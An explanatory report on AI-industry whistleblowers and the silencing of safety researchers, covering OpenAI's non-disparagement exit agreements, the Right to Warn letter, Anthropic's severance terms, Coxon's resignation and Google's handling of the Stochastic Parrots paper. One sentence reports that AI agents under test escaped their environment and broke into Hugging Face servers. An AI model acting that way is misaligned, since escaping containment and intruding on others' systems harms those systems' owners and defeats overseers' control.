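# AI whistleblowers and the silencing of researchers who warn about AI risk

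## Who is a whistleblower in the AI industry, and what counts as silencing one?

A whistleblower is a person with inside access to an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report. In the AI industry, these organisations are mostly companies that train large models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. The warnings range from complaints about skipped safety tests to the fear that a future system will escape human control. Since 2024, several employees have made such warnings public, and some of them say their employers tried to keep them quiet, though the employers generally give a different account.

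Scholars define whistleblowing more broadly than most statutes do. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2018) quotes a definition covering "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under an employer's control. The wording goes back to the American researchers Near and Miceli, whose *Organizational dissidence* (1985) modelled whistleblowing as a decision by members of an organization who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing, followed by a reaction from the people in charge. Under this definition, an employee can blow the whistle on something lawful, and can do so by telling a manager. The law protects only people who make a protected disclosure, meaning a report that qualifies because of its content, its recipient and the person who makes it, and many whistleblowers in the ordinary sense have never made one.

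### Employees, outside researchers and public critics

Most whistleblowers work, or used to work, for the organisation they report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, with dates from 1978 to 2020, and found that at least 90% were insiders. The two clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich. A sample of famous cases is weak evidence about AI staff in particular, but the reason for the pattern, that insiders know things outsiders don't, applies to AI too. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the people who built a model are often the only ones who know enough to see what is wrong with it.

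Those people also depend heavily on the company. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Many AI workers in the United States hold visas tied to their jobs, so they can lose the right to stay if they are dismissed. Safety researchers face a further difficulty, which lawyers call "duty speech". Finding problems is their job, so an employer can argue that a researcher who reported one was doing that job, not whistleblowing. Whistleblower statutes often don't cover contractors.

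Outside researchers who test a company's product are in a weaker position still, because the company can cut off their access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes terms of service that often prohibit safety research, exposing researchers to account bans or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal shield for good-faith testing like the one outside cybersecurity testers already have. A researcher with an ordinary account has no inside access, so she is not a whistleblower. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or investigate its incidents, may well have such access, and Ganz and Koch want the law to cover them and their staff.

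Public critics are writers, campaigners and academics who may know nothing confidential but need a social network or an advertising service to reach an audience. Whistleblower law does not apply to them. They risk account restrictions, meaning suspension, removal, reduced reach or refusal of advertising. Some AI developers own large services of this kind, as Google owns YouTube. Insiders also depend on these services once they go public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, he posted his letter on X, where it drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

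### Telling the company, a regulator or the public

Employees usually report a problem internally first, in "the great majority of cases" according to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*. In Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers, half made their first report internally, and at least 83% had reported externally by their last. Reporting internally exposes no secrets and gives the company a chance to fix the problem. But it also identifies the employee to people who can punish her and who may be responsible for the problem.

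Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems smarter than people, and wrote a memo about weak security at the company. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarised what Aschenbrenner said about it in a 2024 interview. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI formally warned him for sharing the memo with the board, and that when the company later fired him, he was told the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned again. He also said OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information.

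A report to a regulator keeps the information away from competitors and reaches someone with legal powers, at least in principle. But the agency may lack the technical staff to understand the report, and Ganz and Koch regard the expectation that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowing. The report may also fall outside the law's protection. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, for example, gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers, but, as Katyal explains, only when they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

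Going public can get politicians to act faster than either of the other routes, but it has the least legal protection. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers responded to Coxon's warning by calling for new rules. The speaker of the New York City Council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, asked him to appear at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). International best practice protects public disclosure where the danger is urgent or grave, or where wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed, but Ganz and Koch decline to recommend such a rule for the United States because it has no precedent there. A person who publishes confidential material can be sued for breach of contract, and cannot take the material back if it turns out to help a rival or an attacker.

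### When the danger breaks no law

Most whistleblower statutes protect reports of lawbreaking. This works well for fraud, where the harm and the offence are much the same, but poorly for AI, because the harms that most worry safety staff have not happened yet and few laws forbid the conduct that might lead to them.

Suppose a company publishes a safety policy promising certain safeguards before it releases a powerful model. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model without them. An engineer tells a state agency, and the company fires her. Bommasani and colleagues use such a release as their example of conduct that may clearly pose a risk and break company policy without violating any existing law. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees who report violations of a law or regulation. A company's own policy is neither, so under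 that statute alone the engineer has a poor case unless her lawyer can argue that the release violated some other law.

Drew reported a similar case, based on company documents, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 in breach of a safety policy it had just published. The governor of California had signed SB 53 that same week. The law requires the largest frontier developers (companies that train the models that use the most computation, above 10^26 operations under the law) to follow their own safety policies. Under SB 53, the engineer's report can count as a report of lawbreaking.

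Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on how its own safety policy is interpreted. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. An employee with the same concern could not have known in advance whether she was reporting a violation of the law or just unclear wording in the framework.

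Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, give another reason not to make company policy the test. They argue that if whistleblowers were protected only when a company broke its own rules, companies would have a reason to write weak ones. They prefer statutes that base protection on how serious and how likely the danger is, and some existing statutes do this. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", railroad workers may report hazardous conditions, and Illinois protects reports of danger by employees in general. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations, but Illinois is another.

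Even a danger standard may be hard to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that experts disagree widely about AI risks and that the nature and timing of these risks are hard to determine in advance, so an employee may struggle to prove a danger "substantial and specific". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear what would have happened under present law to an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body. A company lawyer could have called the danger speculation in June, before the disclosure put it on record. Sayidali and colleagues are more hopeful about the standard itself, since courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

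### The "Right to Warn" letter

This gap was one of the grievances behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. In the weeks before the letter, the press had reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or lose their vested equity, the share-like pay they had already earned.

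The signatories reasoned that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Until effective government oversight exists, employees are among the few who can hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, ordinary whistleblower law concentrated on illegal activity, and some of them feared retaliation, meaning harm such as dismissal or demotion in response to a report. They asked the companies for four commitments:

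1. To make or enforce no non-disparagement clause (a contract term that forbids criticism, even when it is true and reveals no secret) covering concerns about risk, and to take away no vested economic benefit in response to such criticism.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns to the public so long as they protect trade secrets.
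4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth drew the sharpest criticism. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whose reply thezvi reproduced, wrote that leaks of confidential information from AI companies "can be outright dangerous" and that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit. He thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. He also feared the letter would endanger an informal bargain in which the companies let staff voice fears of catastrophe as long as nobody leaked. He overstates what the letter would allow, since the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process wherever one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and if the employee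 decides, Achiam's description is close to accurate.

Others wondered what the signatories were warning about. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in that day's press coverage, about Microsoft's testing of a product built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft denied it at the time. The signatories might have given so little detail because of confidentiality agreements or because they had nothing to reveal, and the letter alone doesn't show which. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employers, but he wanted the right to warn in place before anyone needed it. OpenAI responded that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment.

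### Silencing and its look-alikes

Silencing someone means stopping or deterring a warning because of what it reveals or whom it criticises. A company can do this by contract, dismissal or lawsuit, or by cutting off an account. It can also silence people it has taken no action against, through a chilling effect, when they see what happened to a colleague and keep quiet. Outsiders can usually establish that a company took a measure and that it made speaking harder. The company's reason is much harder to establish, and several innocent reasons can lead to the same action.

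Confidentiality is the most important of them, and the case for it is strong. A competitor who learns a training method gets years of research for nothing. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A description of an unrepaired security hole helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to rivals without penalty. People who fear AI often want more of this secrecy. In his memo, for example, Aschenbrenner called for better protection of OpenAI's weights and methods against foreign spies.

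Information legally counts as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has economic value for that reason, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to protect it. Katyal observes that nobody outside a company can check a claim of secrecy without seeing the information, so companies can make the claim for material that would fail this test. According to Bullock and Arnold, OpenAI's exit agreements would have stopped former staff from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts, which plainly fail the test.

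Misconduct is another possible reason for a dismissal. A person who has raised a safety concern can also have mistreated a colleague, and raising the concern gives no immunity for that. An accusation of misconduct can also be a pretext. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her objections; she denies the discrimination. The timing does not show which account is true. The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 involves both misconduct and confidentiality. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, while they say it put corporate interests before safety.

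On social networks, error is a serious alternative explanation for apparent silencing. Automated systems suspend accounts and reject advertisements in large numbers, and they make mistakes. A critic who loses an account the day after a harsh post has grounds for suspicion but not much evidence, because the same thing happens to people who have criticised nobody. To build a stronger case, the critic would need to know how often comparable users lose their accounts anyway.

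Sometimes a company hears a warning and disagrees, or agrees and does nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, said that in 2023 he urged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. If so, OpenAI ignored him, which may have been a grave mistake, but he remained free to repeat the warning. The paperwork OpenAI gave him when he resigned the following year would have taken that freedom away.

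## How do contracts and equity keep staff quiet?

When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, OpenAI asked him to sign a general release, in which an employee gives up any legal claims against the company, for example over an unfair dismissal, usually in exchange for some money. Many employers ask for one, but OpenAI's also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, backed by a threat to vested equity. Few outsiders knew this until 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the agreement. Five days later she published leaked company documents that showed how OpenAI got people to sign.

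### OpenAI's exit agreement, step by step

OpenAI paid staff partly in "profit participation units", which work much like shares, and many employees got more of their pay in units than in salary. Under a condition in the onboarding paperwork, anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims", or their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus* reprints the condition in full. It applied to vested units, since unvested ones went back to the company anyway, which is normal. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the condition much thought, understandably, because a general release ordinarily means a waiver of claims and the condition didn't mention criticism.

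Departing employees received the release, a long contract that combined the waiver with several other promises. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post meant to identify who had signed, quotes the main ones. Employees agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Piper's example of a possible breach was a former employee telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper is poor. Anyone who broke the promise was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

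The release also required employees to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", and by Piper's account even admitting that the agreement existed would have violated it. So people who had signed couldn't warn their colleagues what to expect on leaving or explain why they had stopped talking about the company. Outsiders could take their silence to mean that they had no complaints.

OpenAI also rushed people to sign. Vox found two cases in which the termination papers expired after seven days, although the onboarding contract allowed 60. The company gave more time when people asked, but anyone who didn't ask had a week to find a lawyer and make a decision that could be worth millions of dollars. When employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude them from tender offers, the occasional company-organised sales that are the only way for holders to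 sell their units. People who had signed had reason to worry about this too, because OpenAI could exclude them at its discretion, without proving that they had broken any promise.

Finally, the release sent disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator rather than a judge decides the case. The hearing is normally closed, the decision is often confidential, and the loser has very limited grounds for appeal. Arbitration therefore makes a legally doubtful clause more useful to a company. A court might well have refused to enforce OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, and every other signer could have learned from the public ruling that they were free to speak. If an arbitrator had made the same decision privately, it would have freed one person, and the others might never have heard about it. Sayidali and colleagues write that companies use arbitration clauses to "keep disputes out of view",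 and the federal bills they discuss would stop AI companies from imposing these clauses on whistleblowers in advance.

OpenAI's leaders said they had missed the problem. Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have", as Gizmodo reported. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier. Leaked documents cast doubt on both accounts. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation documents, dated April 2023, that gave the holding company for OpenAI's equity sweeping powers over that equity. Kwon had signed a separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox's report, telling departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". A chief executive can sign incorporation papers without studying every clause, so Altman's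 signature doesn't prove that he knew. Kwon's letter is harder to explain as an oversight, because it states the threat plainly in one sentence.

### How much criticism did the clause stop?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Some had moved to jobs in which they might have to judge OpenAI. Paul Christiano, for example, was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung was chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The post argued that the public could hardly trust people to evaluate or regulate a company if they had a legal duty not to criticise it. But being on the list showed only that someone had left OpenAI, and several of those listed wrote in to say that they had never signed such an agreement.

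Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed the clause, thought the post exaggerated the conflict. He argued that officials and evaluators rarely need to disparage a company as part of their work and usually avoid doing so to look impartial. He still called OpenAI's conduct "highly inappropriate". He thought OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had enforced the clause, so the effect depended on how constrained each person felt, and some may not have noticed the clause when they signed.

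One signer with ties to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a similar account in the comments. It had never occurred to this person that OpenAI might take back equity, and they had assumed that the non-disparagement clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Other pressures had mattered more. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already cover anything an employee learns on the inside, so the clause only adds a ban on criticism based on public information. AI companies can also put informal pressure on critics by becoming less willing to collaborate on research, or by making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

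If that is right, removing non-disparagement clauses would leave most of the silence in place. But it is one person's account, and the clause mattered more to others. Soumith Chintala, an AI engineer who at first doubted Piper's story, said that several former OpenAI employees had confirmed it to him and said it was why they never said anything negative about their time there. People with most of their savings in OpenAI units probably had the strongest reason to worry, whereas the METR signer had sold theirs the year before.

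### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022. He left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can), and he refused to sign the release. Sayidali and colleagues valued the vested equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million. According to thezvi, that was 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI and to talk about the release, since he had never accepted its secrecy clause. He still had an ordinary duty of confidentiality, so he was not free to publish the company's secrets.

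Kokotajlo may not have been the only former employee to refuse the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three others who weren't bound by it, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, though some or all of them may never have been offered it. Kokotajlo stands out for the size of his known sacrifice, which he made without knowing that he would get the money back.

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first report. Altman wrote on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". On 23 May, according to NBC Los Angeles, the company told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its standard exit papers. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from those papers and release former staff from it. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that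 we're only changing this language now". Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage and note that the law had offered him little protection.

OpenAI also said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone. This may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because the threat could keep staff quiet without being carried out. As thezvi puts it, "the threat is stronger than its execution". Cancelling someone's units would probably have led to a lawsuit and exposed the whole arrangement, so the company gained more from leaving people unsure what it would do.

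The reversal left several things unsettled:

- OpenAI made an exception for clauses that were "mutual", where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Piper believed that this covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably the people who had left to found Anthropic.
- The wording varied. Some people got an email "releasing" them from the clause, while others read only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The signer with ties to METR pointed out that the contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear.
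- The promise not to cancel units did not limit the company's control over who could sell them.
- Some people were still under the duty of secrecy. One former employee from 2017 received a release from the non-disparagement clause and then realised that he or she was still not allowed to admit that the clause had existed. OpenAI gave permission when asked, but not everyone would have thought to ask.

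It was hard to tell how many people OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, but only five people had publicly confirmed theirs when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared. The post suggested a remedy modelled on the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that the company has received one. Similarly, former employees who were free to speak could say so, which would make the silence of the others stronger evidence that they were still bound.

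The count of public statements is an imperfect test, because people may keep quiet for other reasons. Most people don't want to join a public row about a former employer, and many had no criticism to make. Piper later said that everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the email, apart from people with mutual clauses. People who left earlier had to write to the company, which reliably released them. Piper had invited people still under the clause to contact her in confidence, so she would probably have heard if OpenAI had not released many of them. Her evidence is better than the count of public statements, and it suggests that OpenAI largely kept its promise.

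### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A few weeks later OpenAI's contracts were also criticized for discouraging reports to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the trade in shares and other investments. In a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024, they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They wanted the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements immediately and to check whether the company's recent changes were enough to comply with its rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate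 alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

Whistleblowers also gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against such agreements for more than a decade. He said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect on the right to speak up and to "receive due compensation". The SEC pays rewards for some successful tips, so an agreement that stops employees from collecting these rewards removes a reason to report.

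On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, asking him to say within two weeks whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked it for permission to give information to federal authorities. The last question matters because an employee who has to ask the company before reporting it reveals that she wants to report it. OpenAI had announced its changes in May, but the assurances it gave then covered criticism and equity, not reports to regulators.

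No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC does not normally announce its investigations, so it may have investigated and found nothing, or never opened an inquiry. The claim that OpenAI's agreements broke SEC rules therefore remains an allegation.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had come to see this as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report on OpenAI.

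He also stressed that Anthropic had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity". Severance is extra money, often a few weeks' or months' salary, that a company offers to someone who is leaving. An employee who refuses to exchange her silence for it keeps everything she has already earned, although she may need the money, particularly if she has just lost her job. Employees leaving OpenAI, by contrast, had to give up their right to criticise the company to keep equity they already owned.

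The secrecy of Anthropic's agreements caused more argument. McCandlish had written that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. A critic who had seen some of them replied that they clearly forbade people to mention the clause. McCandlish answered that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential agreement, only that everyone could now talk about having signed one. He added that the company would still honour mutual agreements. Both sides therefore accept that Anthropic may have asked some people to keep the clause secret, but they disagree about whether "unclear" was an honest description.

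### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had no vested equity to lose when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had been there for four months, and his equity would have begun to vest after six, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Anyone who leaves that early loses their equity, whether or not they speak out. Coxon could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then published the same post. He lost his equity because of when he left, whereas Kokotajlo risked his money specifically for the right to speak.

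But waiting would have given Coxon a reason to keep quiet. People who own shares in a company lose money if their warnings lower the shares' value, even if no contract forbids them to speak. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so damage to its reputation could have lost its staff a lot of money. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", which counts against the suspicion that he was helping a competitor.

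The post had passed 115 million views when Axios spoke to him. Once it was out, a non-disparagement clause could have done little to limit its audience, and trying to enforce one would probably have made that audience larger. Nothing in the Axios interview suggests that Anthropic tried to stop him.

However, Coxon's warning consisted mostly of opinion. He argued that competition was pushing both companies towards AI that improves itself, and that their safety work could not keep up. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon never called the safety work fake. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what it would do under more pressure. An employee can say all this without revealing anything confidential. Someone who wanted to publish the results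 of a failed safety test they had seen would be restricted by the confidentiality agreement, which the METR signer considered the stronger restraint. The views on Coxon's post are good evidence that a former employee can reach the public, but little evidence of whether he could have brought documents with him.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). It had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did reply. He previously worked at OpenAI and never came under that company's exit agreement. Writing for himself and under his own name, while still employed at Anthropic, he posted that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone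 within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

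## How do companies control what their researchers publish?

Hubinger's post was a personal opinion on social media. Research papers are harder for an employee to publish, because AI companies normally require staff to get approval before submitting one to a journal or conference. Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from Google, where a dispute over one paper in 2020 led staff to share emails, internal rules and drafts with the press.

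### How Google cleared a paper

Google's researchers had to submit every paper for internal approval before sending it out. Reviewers checked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, described the rules in an email to staff, which Platformer reprinted in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the company required two weeks for a review, that papers often needed changes, and that reviewers judged some unsuitable for submission.

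*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Google added a second check for "sensitive topics" in June 2020. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects, such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, Covid-19 and bias in Google's own services.

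Google could intervene at several points. It could discourage a project before anyone had written a draft, or ask for changes during the review. A senior manager could demand a different tone shortly before publication. Google could also reverse its approval, as it did with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In autumn 2020 they wrote a paper with three Google colleagues and two outsiders, one of them Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021), is about large language models, the kind of AI that now runs chatbots. It calls such a model a "stochastic parrot" because the model strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning.

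The paper reported no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found four main worries in the draft. Training large models uses a lot of energy and money. The training text is too vast for anyone to check for racist or sexist material. Work on ever larger models draws effort away from other approaches. Fluent text can fool people into thinking a model understands what it produces. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine already relied on a language model called BERT.

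The authors submitted the draft for internal review on 7 October and got approval a day later, according to Vice. They sent it to a conference and, at the same time, to more than 30 people for comments. In late November a senior manager told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. By Gebru's account, she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and in two months they had only asked her for updates. When she asked what was wrong, she learned that her manager could read her the feedback from a confidential document, but she could not know who had written it.

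Dean gave two reasons. The first was that the authors had allowed one day for a review that needed two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for comments. Bender and Dean agree that the paper had received approval but disagree over whether that approval was valid. According to a staff letter quoted by Vice, Google's own review system showed that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. If those figures are right, Google was enforcing a rule that it usually ignored.

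Dean's second reason was that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because, he wrote, it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references and mentioned some efforts to reduce costs and measure bias, though it argued that they fell short.

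The following February, Dean objected more specifically to environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). He probably meant the draft's estimate that one training method produced 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Gebru answered that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the source, but that doesn't show that the number was right. An error that large would justify asking for a correction, but it doesn't explain as well the choice Google gave the authors, because a version without Google's names would have contained the same number. Google may have refused to put its name to work it considered poor, as any employer might, but that would mean it was more concerned about its association with the paper than about the accuracy of the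 published record.

The paper was still published, after the conference accepted it on 22 December. Bender (2022) noted in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk on the paper's history, that the conference's main reviewers had finished before the dispute reached the press, so the publicity did not influence them. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and its acknowledgments state that some of the paper's seven authors "were required by their employer to remove their names".

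### The end of Gebru's employment

According to Dean, Gebru responded to the order by asking Google to name everyone it had consulted about the paper and to show her their exact feedback. He said she wrote that otherwise she would leave and "work on an end date". She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, describing how managers had handled the paper and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference".

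On 2 December Google ended Gebru's employment. In the company's email, which Business Insider printed as Gebru quoted it, Google refused her conditions and said it was accepting her resignation, but with immediate effect, because parts of her message to the group were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said she had not resigned, but had set out conditions that she meant to discuss after her holiday.

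Google has always called Gebru's departure a resignation, while she has always called it a firing. They agree on most of the events. She said she would leave if Google refused her terms, Google refused, and Google then chose the date. Google cited her message to the group as the reason for the hurry, so even in its version she did not leave in the way she had proposed. What offended the company in that message is less clear. Part of it complained about the treatment of the paper, but Dean's email to staff objected to the part about diversity work.

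Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. An early version, quoted in KUNC's *Google Employees Say Scientist's Ouster Was 'Unprecedented Research Censorship'* (2020), also accused the company of racism and retaliation. Google finished investigating her exit in February 2021 but did not disclose its findings. Dean apologised for a lack of "sensitivity" but did not say the decision was wrong, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). The company promised a simpler publication process and new procedures for sensitive departures.

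### Mitchell's dismissal

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, the day it announced the end of that investigation. She had publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru and had used automated software to search her own emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google's security system had detected her moving large amounts of data and locked her account in January.

When Google fired Mitchell, it said it had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" of confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, Axios, 2021). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported that when Google locked her account, before the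 firing, her union said it was "concerned" about retaliation.

These accounts can both be true. An employee may break a security rule while gathering evidence of discrimination, and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against a critic than against anyone else. Google has not published what Mitchell took or how it had treated other employees who moved similar files, and both facts would be needed to settle the matter. The dismissal is weaker evidence of control over research than the order to retract the paper, because Google's stated reason for dismissing her had nothing to do with anything she wanted to publish.

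### Papers that Google softened

Reuters found three other papers from 2020 that Google's reviewers had asked authors to change. The evidence for these requests is better than in Gebru's case because reporters saw drafts or correspondence, or spoke to people who knew the earlier wording.

| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | "Concerns" about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization; a mention of YouTube | The systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no mention of Google products |
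| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes made by Google Translate | A softer reference; a separate sentence mentions fixing inaccurate translations |
| Extracting training data from language models | Warnings that leaks of personal data and copyrighted text could break the law | No discussion of those legal risks |

A manager told Google's researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in the first paper, but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". The published version did not credit them, and Reuters could not find out why.

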